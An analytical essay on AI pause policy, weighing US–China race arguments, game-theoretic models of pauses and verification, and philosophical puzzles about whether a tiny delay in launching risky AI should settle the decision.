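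Cruz makes his fullest statement in El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*. He says that the United States is about six months ahead of China, and that if the government shut down the American industry, China would catch up in six months and then pull far ahead, leaving Americans without the tools to defend themselves. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a pause on the most advanced systems and a treaty with China, disagrees. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he says that Chinese companies train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow China too. He adds that a pause would show that the United States is serious about a deal. Representative Brett Guthrie rejected the idea that China would limit itself if America did.

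Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a way to compare Cruz's claim with Casar's. Let G be the leader's advantage in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. As the gap shrinks, the follower has less left to copy and has to rely on its own research. A follower that is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader catches up in six months, as Cruz says. If 41% of its progress comes from the leader, it needs 7.6 months, and if 81% does, it needs twelve. Gan takes the twelve months from an estimate by the AI Futures Project and works backwards to the 81%, so the model doesn't show that China really depends on American AI so heavily.

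Catching up is also different from choosing to race. Rendall and colleagues argue that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Wu's announcement doesn't establish what the Chinese government's policy is, and public statements can't rule out a secret programme.

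Neither government has agreed to slow down in response to the calls for restraint. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it wouldn't commit either country to a slower pace.

If China isn't racing yet, American talk of a race could persuade it to start. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about how soon AI will automate its own research, agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will need a global treaty.

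Even purely selfish rivals don't always race. Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each either pause or accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they fear losing control less than they fear losing the race, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they fear catastrophe more, each may be willing to pause if the other does, but they would have to trust each other. If they fear it more still, each does best to pause even if the other races. A leader with a large advantage may also pause while the country behind races to overtake it.

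Two models of competing companies suggest that a company may hold back if its rivals do, provided the danger is high enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies can't sustain a slow pace when the danger is low, but at intermediate danger both racing and going slowly are stable. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk is high relative to profits, each company would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. If the companies can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition.

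In these models, the competitors' choices depend on how dangerous they believe AI to be. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as signs that concern is rising, but most of the people polled don't decide whether a country races.

### As slowly as possible without losing

If a pause did not lead to a deal with China, the AI Futures Project would want the United States to go as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland adds that the United States should meanwhile try to slow China down.

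In Gan's model of a leading country and a follower, the risk of a global catastrophe is lower if the leader goes somewhat faster than the slowest speed that would keep it ahead. At full speed the leader uses half its computing power to make AI more capable, and if both countries race, the risk is 80%. The leader could cut that share to 0.85% and still finish just ahead, after 47 months instead of 18. But the risk would fall only to 72%, because the follower would be developing dangerous AI of its own for most of that time. With a share of 2.5%, the risk would be 57%. With a share of 5%, and a quarter of all computing power going to safety research, it would be 41%.

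Some domestic rules make catastrophe more likely while the follower races. A ceiling on monthly risk raises the chance of global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and requiring researchers to use older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, so the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. Amodei's proposed waiting period works similarly, which is a reason to want China to adopt one too.

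A pause works much better if the leader moves its researchers to safety work. The risk then falls from 80% to 29% if the leader pauses alone for twelve months, and to 27% if both countries do. The leader therefore gets nearly all the benefit of a twelve-month pause without an agreement. But it can't pause alone for longer without being overtaken, whereas a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

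All these figures assume that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one of them finishes, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. If each country has to get through its own dangerous period, the risk after the same 24-month joint pause is 79%. The risk estimates also start from a scenario that the AI Futures Project invented as an example. The model is better evidence about which policies depend on a rival's behaviour than about how dangerous AI is.

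### How long an agreement could last

In Gan's example, each country scores 2.5 if both keep to a pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If a cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race, and c is the chance of being caught, cheating doesn't pay as long as

1.0c + 3.2(1 − c) ≤ 2.5,

which means that c must be at least 32%. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat to make cheating unattractive. At exactly 32%, though, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

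The time available to detect cheating shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. At the start, a cheating follower would need twelve months to overtake the leader, but after two years it would need fewer than six. Inspections therefore have to become more frequent, and after almost 19 months they cost more than the countries gain from the pause. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to nearly 32 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original inspection cost the agreement would never start.

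Gan chose the scores and costs for illustration, so 19 months is not a forecast. But the reason for the time limit should worry anyone who wants a pause of many years, such as the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's own plan. In the model, a treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would stop the limit from shrinking, but countries would have to agree to much more.

### A tenth of a percentage point for a year

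People also disagree about how much danger a government would knowingly accept to have advanced AI sooner. In an online dispute about pausing AI, one participant was willing to accept about 0.1% more existential risk to avoid a year's delay. The other would be extremely surprised if any government facing that trade-off directly accepted it, and guessed that society would accept closer to 0.01%. If the risk is of extinction, 0.1% means an expected 8.3 million deaths, and 0.01% means 830,000.

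The first participant explained that the higher figure allowed for outside shocks. If each year brings a 1% chance of an upheaval that leaves AI in worse hands, and such an upheaval would raise the risk by ten percentage points, then a year of waiting adds 0.1 percentage points through such upheavals alone. Without these shocks, the participant would accept only 0.002%.

Governments' behaviour doesn't settle the matter. They live with a risk of nuclear war that they could probably reduce, which suggests they tolerate more danger than they would vote for. They may also judge a risk differently when it comes from carrying on as usual. A government that would refuse to add 0.1% to the risk by speeding AI up might also refuse to remove 0.1% by slowing it down.

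A race makes this kind of inconsistency easier, because each government can tell itself that its rival would impose the risk anyway. Officials who would reject an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk to get the benefits a year earlier might accept a whole percentage point to keep a three-month lead. If the average person has 40 years left to live, that extra point would reduce their life expectancy by almost five months.

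## Whether a very small delay should settle a decision

Someone who accepts that even a very small delay should settle a decision would postpone extinction by an hour, or a second, whatever else they had to give up. Häggström advises anyone on track to destroy the world to take any chance of delay, and that advice is hard to fault. But it has strange results as a rule for deciding when to launch a risky but useful technology.

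### One more hour, every hour

The philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). If the drinker is immortal, waiting another day is always better, so someone who always picks the better day never tastes the wine. Since no day is best, a sensible drinker eventually settles for one of the many good days.

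Suppose a superintelligence has a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure most diseases. Launching it an hour later would postpone the possible extinction by an hour, so if even that small a delay settles the decision, we should wait. The same reasoning applies an hour later, and it still applies if researchers have meanwhile cut the risk to one in a billion, because waiting would still postpone the possible extinction. The superintelligence would therefore never be launched, and people would keep dying of diseases it could have cured.

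A defender could point out that a safe superintelligence might postpone extinction, for instance by deflecting an asteroid. But then launching and waiting each postpone extinction in some possible futures, so the claim that even a very small delay settles the decision would support both. The claim could be revised to use the average date of extinction. That would give an answer, but sometimes a bad one, because a miserable future lasting a billion years and one hour would rank above a happy one lasting a billion years.

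If a wine's quality equals its age in years, and a mortal drinker has a 2% chance of dying each year, the drinker does best to open the bottle after 50 years. After that, another year improves the wine by less than 2%, which doesn't make up for the chance of dying first. Exchange claims have stopping points for the same reason, since they depend on whether people gain more by waiting than they lose. On Bostrom's figures for a billion-year future, removing a 20% risk of extinction entirely would justify waiting at most 200 million years. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* mentions the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion that humanity might reflect for "a million years" before acting, which is also a finite pause.

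Sometimes it is right to delay forever. If a machine is certain to kill everyone whenever it starts, people should keep putting it off for as long as they can. They lose nothing by waiting, unlike the drinker who never opens the bottle and so misses the wine. Delaying forever is also right if the technology would be useful but the risk never falls far enough to make a launch worthwhile.

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) presents a related puzzle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes it, a person wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. Neighbouring settings feel exactly the same, so each step seems to earn him $10,000 for no extra pain. At the top setting he has $10 million and is in agony.

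Delaying a useful technology one hour at a time can work in a similar way. About 7,000 people die in an hour, so each delay lowers each person's chance of living to see the launch by roughly 1 in 1.2 million, which hardly anyone would notice. But 350,000 such decisions add up to forty years, by which time billions of the people alive today would be dead.

The comments under *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) explain when the self-torturer has a best place to stop. If every step adds the same pain and the same benefit, and the top setting is worse than the bottom, he should never start. If extra money matters less as he gets richer, the best setting may be partway up. Suppose the money at setting n is worth 12√n units and the pain takes away n/2 units. The best setting is 144, where he is 72 units better off than at the start. At setting 1,000, he is about 121 units worse off than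 at the start. Each step adds half a unit of pain, which he mistakenly counts as nothing because he can't feel it.

Knowing the best setting doesn't guarantee that he will stop there. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks a rational person can make a plan and keep to it, knowing that small departures would end in regret. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that he needs a plan. They point out that one more second of browsing the web never stops anyone from finishing a memo, but a writer who wants to finish must still stop at some acceptable moment. A government could likewise decide to launch a technology once the risk falls below some level, or simply recognise that it has waited long enough. Officials who followed the deciding claim could do neither, because another hour would always postpone extinction a little further.

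### When the other effects are unknown

For people alive now, an hour matters about as much as a change of 3 in a million in the risk of extinction. A law or campaign that delays AI by an hour could easily raise or lower that risk by 0.1 percentage points, which matters as much as about two weeks. Whether the law or campaign turns out well will therefore depend almost entirely on its effect on the risk.

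If the act is equally likely to raise or lower the risk, the two possibilities cancel out on average, and the hour remains a reason to act. But if 40 years are at stake and the chance that the act raises the risk is more than about 50.14%, the expected harm exceeds the value of the hour. If a million years are at stake, the threshold is about 50.000006%.

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road in *Cluelessness*. This delays other people's journeys by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child they have if they conceive one that day. Everything that child does is then a consequence of the good deed. These effects don't cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, their total will on average be about 80 away from zero.

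The unforeseeable effects of an act can still cancel out in expectation. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Lenman objects that this relies on treating possibilities as equally likely whenever we have no reason to favour one, which can lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover is one colour, the chance that it is red could be one in two or one in ten, depending on whether you divide the possibilities into red and not red or into ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits, but that it is clearly sound for pairs of stories that mirror each other exactly.

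Greaves calls these cases simple. In complex cases, the reasons on each side don't mirror each other, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Malaria nets, for example, save children but also affect population size, and the arguments that the world has too many people are quite different from the arguments that it has too few. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects this distinction between simple and complex cases, and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

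If the distinction holds, a pause in AI development is a complex case. Time for safety research counts in its favour, unused chips and less careful rivals count against it, and there is no reason to expect these to balance to within a few parts in a million. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* reports Anthony DiGiovanni's argument that nobody has a justified reason to prefer either pausing AI or continuing. The essay proposes comparing the worst case of each option instead, but finds that these also tie.

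If neither option is better, an extra hour might not settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, who can't say whether six days at the beach with her children would be better or worse than a two-month painting course. If the two were exactly equal, a seventh day at the beach would decide it, but even with the extra day Kay still can't choose. Similarly, an extra hour makes a pause slightly better than the same pause without it, but that doesn't make the pause better than carrying on.

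Choosing step by step can even make things worse when nobody can rank the options. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Abraham can't say whether it is better to obey God or to save his son. He sets out to sacrifice Isaac, then turns back at the foot of the mountain, having damaged his son's trust for nothing. A country might similarly pause AI development just long enough to lose its lead, then resume.

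In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton and colleagues defend the common-sense idea of acting on the effects we understand and setting the others aside. In their example, saving a child through a malaria charity is worth 10 units, and granting a sick child's wish through another charity is worth 1. Once the effects on future generations are included, the malaria charity's expected total could be anything from −60 to 15, while the wish charity's is 6, so neither is clearly better. If donors set those effects aside, they should choose the malaria charity.

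This approach works less well for the extra hour. The child who benefits from the nets is not one of the people of the distant future, but those who would gain the hour would also be the ones to die if the act made extinction more likely. Setting aside everyone whose prospects are uncertain would therefore leave nobody whose extra hour could be counted. Kollin and colleagues also allow for setting aside periods of time instead of people. In its simplest form, this would count the hour and ignore everything after it, and so would favour another delay every hour.

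They reject the simplest form of their rule because it can choose an option that is worse whatever happens. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Bob or Carol, depending on a fact that nobody knows. The other gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Carol would get nothing from the first. The second option is better either way, with a total of 20 units against 11. But nobody can say which option is better for Bob or for Carol, so the rule leaves them both out and picks the first option because it is better for Ann. An official who counts an hour's delay because it is certain, and ignores every uncertain effect, could make the same mistake.

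Greaves notes that people also face conflicting, hard-to-weigh reasons when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and that most manage by using their judgement. People can do the same with a pause. But if they consider how much a pause would change the risk of extinction, their estimate will almost always be larger than 3 in a million, so it will outweigh the extra hour.

### Do 8,766 hours make a year?

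An hour is still not too small to count. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to ignore an act's effects because they are tiny or imperceptible. In the most famous of his cases, as the New Statesman retells it, a torturer who turns a dial from one to 1,000 causes a victim agony and obviously acts wrongly. Parfit then imagines a thousand torturers who each turn the dials of a thousand victims by one notch. No torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, but all the victims end up in agony.

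*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* quotes a similar argument from Parfit about extra life. A community of just over a million people can give either one person an extra year or everyone else an extra minute. The year seems more important, but if the community chose it once for each member, everyone would end up about a year worse off than if it had always chosen the minutes, because a million minutes is about two years.

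A commenter objects that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is fine by itself. For example, taking one painkiller is harmless, but taking fifty in fifty minutes is not. The post's author replies that the painkillers interact, whereas saving Bob from a year of pain is worth the same whether or not anyone saves Jim. Small effects add up in Parfit's way only if they are independent. Delays to a technology often aren't independent, as the table shows for 8,766 one-hour delays (there are 8,766 hours in a year).

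| How the one-hour delays happen | Total delay |
|---|---|
| One after another, and nobody makes up the lost time | 1 year |
| One after another, but developers make up 94% of each hour | 22 days |
| All in the same hour, at 8,766 offices that must each approve the launch | 1 hour |
| One each for 8,766 rival developers who are level with each other | 1 hour |

If 8,766 offices all delay a launch during the same hour, the launch would be just as late even if one of them were on time. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson) discusses sets of acts like this, which together are more than enough to cause a harm. Parfit first used such cases to argue that people must consider the effects of what they do together as well as the effects of each act. Four years later, in a draft called *What We Together Do* (1988), he decided that he had been mistaken and that we never need to appeal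 to those joint effects. On his later view, no single late office postpones the launch, because its own lateness makes no difference.

A delay can also make no difference nearly every time and still matter on average. Suppose a board approves launches once a month. Developers who are an hour late usually still make the meeting, but about one time in 730 they miss it and have to wait another month, or 730 hours. The average delay is therefore still one hour, so an hour's delay isn't harmless just because it almost never changes the launch date.

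Separate hours of delay can add up to a year, but the deaths of people whom the technology could have saved add up too. Parfit's argument is therefore a reason to count small effects on both sides, and it doesn't support the claim that a very small delay should settle a decision.

### Whose risk is it to take?

Some people think certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences. An online essay also called *Cluelessness* points out that someone who can't predict the far future can still avoid dishonesty and show compassion. In the same way, they could still have a duty not to endanger people without their consent.

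Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi as a bridge begins to open in front of them. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström adds that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom OpenAI's models might endanger. Promising to jump a different bridge an hour later wouldn't make the driver's offer acceptable. If the wrong lies in risking people's lives without their permission, an hour's delay doesn't change it.

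Häggström doesn't think everyone should have a veto, because a single objector could then stop any project that affects many people. But if some people can't opt out, the project doesn't have everyone's informed consent in the medical sense. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Voters could give an extra hour or an earlier cure as much weight as they liked.

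A duty never to impose any risk of extinction would forbid almost everything. Even crossing a street has some tiny chance of leading to a global catastrophe, and Häggström wouldn't object to an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. The duty therefore needs a threshold, which has to limit the combined risk of many acts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. If companies treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, the cumulative risk would pass 50% after 35 releases.

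Many people also think that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to stop someone else from causing one. Suppose that at noon a rival will switch on a machine that is certain to kill everyone. You can block it only by switching on your own machine, which will kill everyone at one o'clock. Under the deciding claim, you should switch on yours. Someone who believes that it is always wrong to kill innocent people would refuse, but could still agree that extinction at one is better than extinction at noon. A duty based on consent might allow you to switch it on, since most people would probably accept the extra hour if you could ask them.

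This distinction affects the argument that a developer should go ahead because a rival would do so anyway. A developer who is forbidden to risk everyone's lives must hold back even if the rival is more dangerous. That rule is easier to defend if the two risks are nearly equal than if the rival is far more dangerous, since holding back would then put everyone in greater danger to keep one developer's conscience clean.

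### When an hour can still decide

An extra hour is a good reason to choose one option over another when the two are otherwise equal. Buridan's ass, a donkey in an old philosophical example, starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. One more straw on one bale would give it a reason. Suppose engineers find that two rockets have the same chance of deflecting an asteroid, cost the same and are equally safe to launch. If one of them would delay the impact by an hour even without deflecting the asteroid, the engineers should use that one.

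An hour's delay can also settle a decision when extinction is almost certain and no alternative would raise the chance of survival by more than a few in a million. Suppose an asteroid will hit tomorrow, and engineers can either delay it by an hour or try a plan with a 1 in 100,000 chance of deflecting it. They should try the plan, because even counting only people alive now, it is worth as much as a delay of three and a half hours. If they have no such plan, they should choose the delay.
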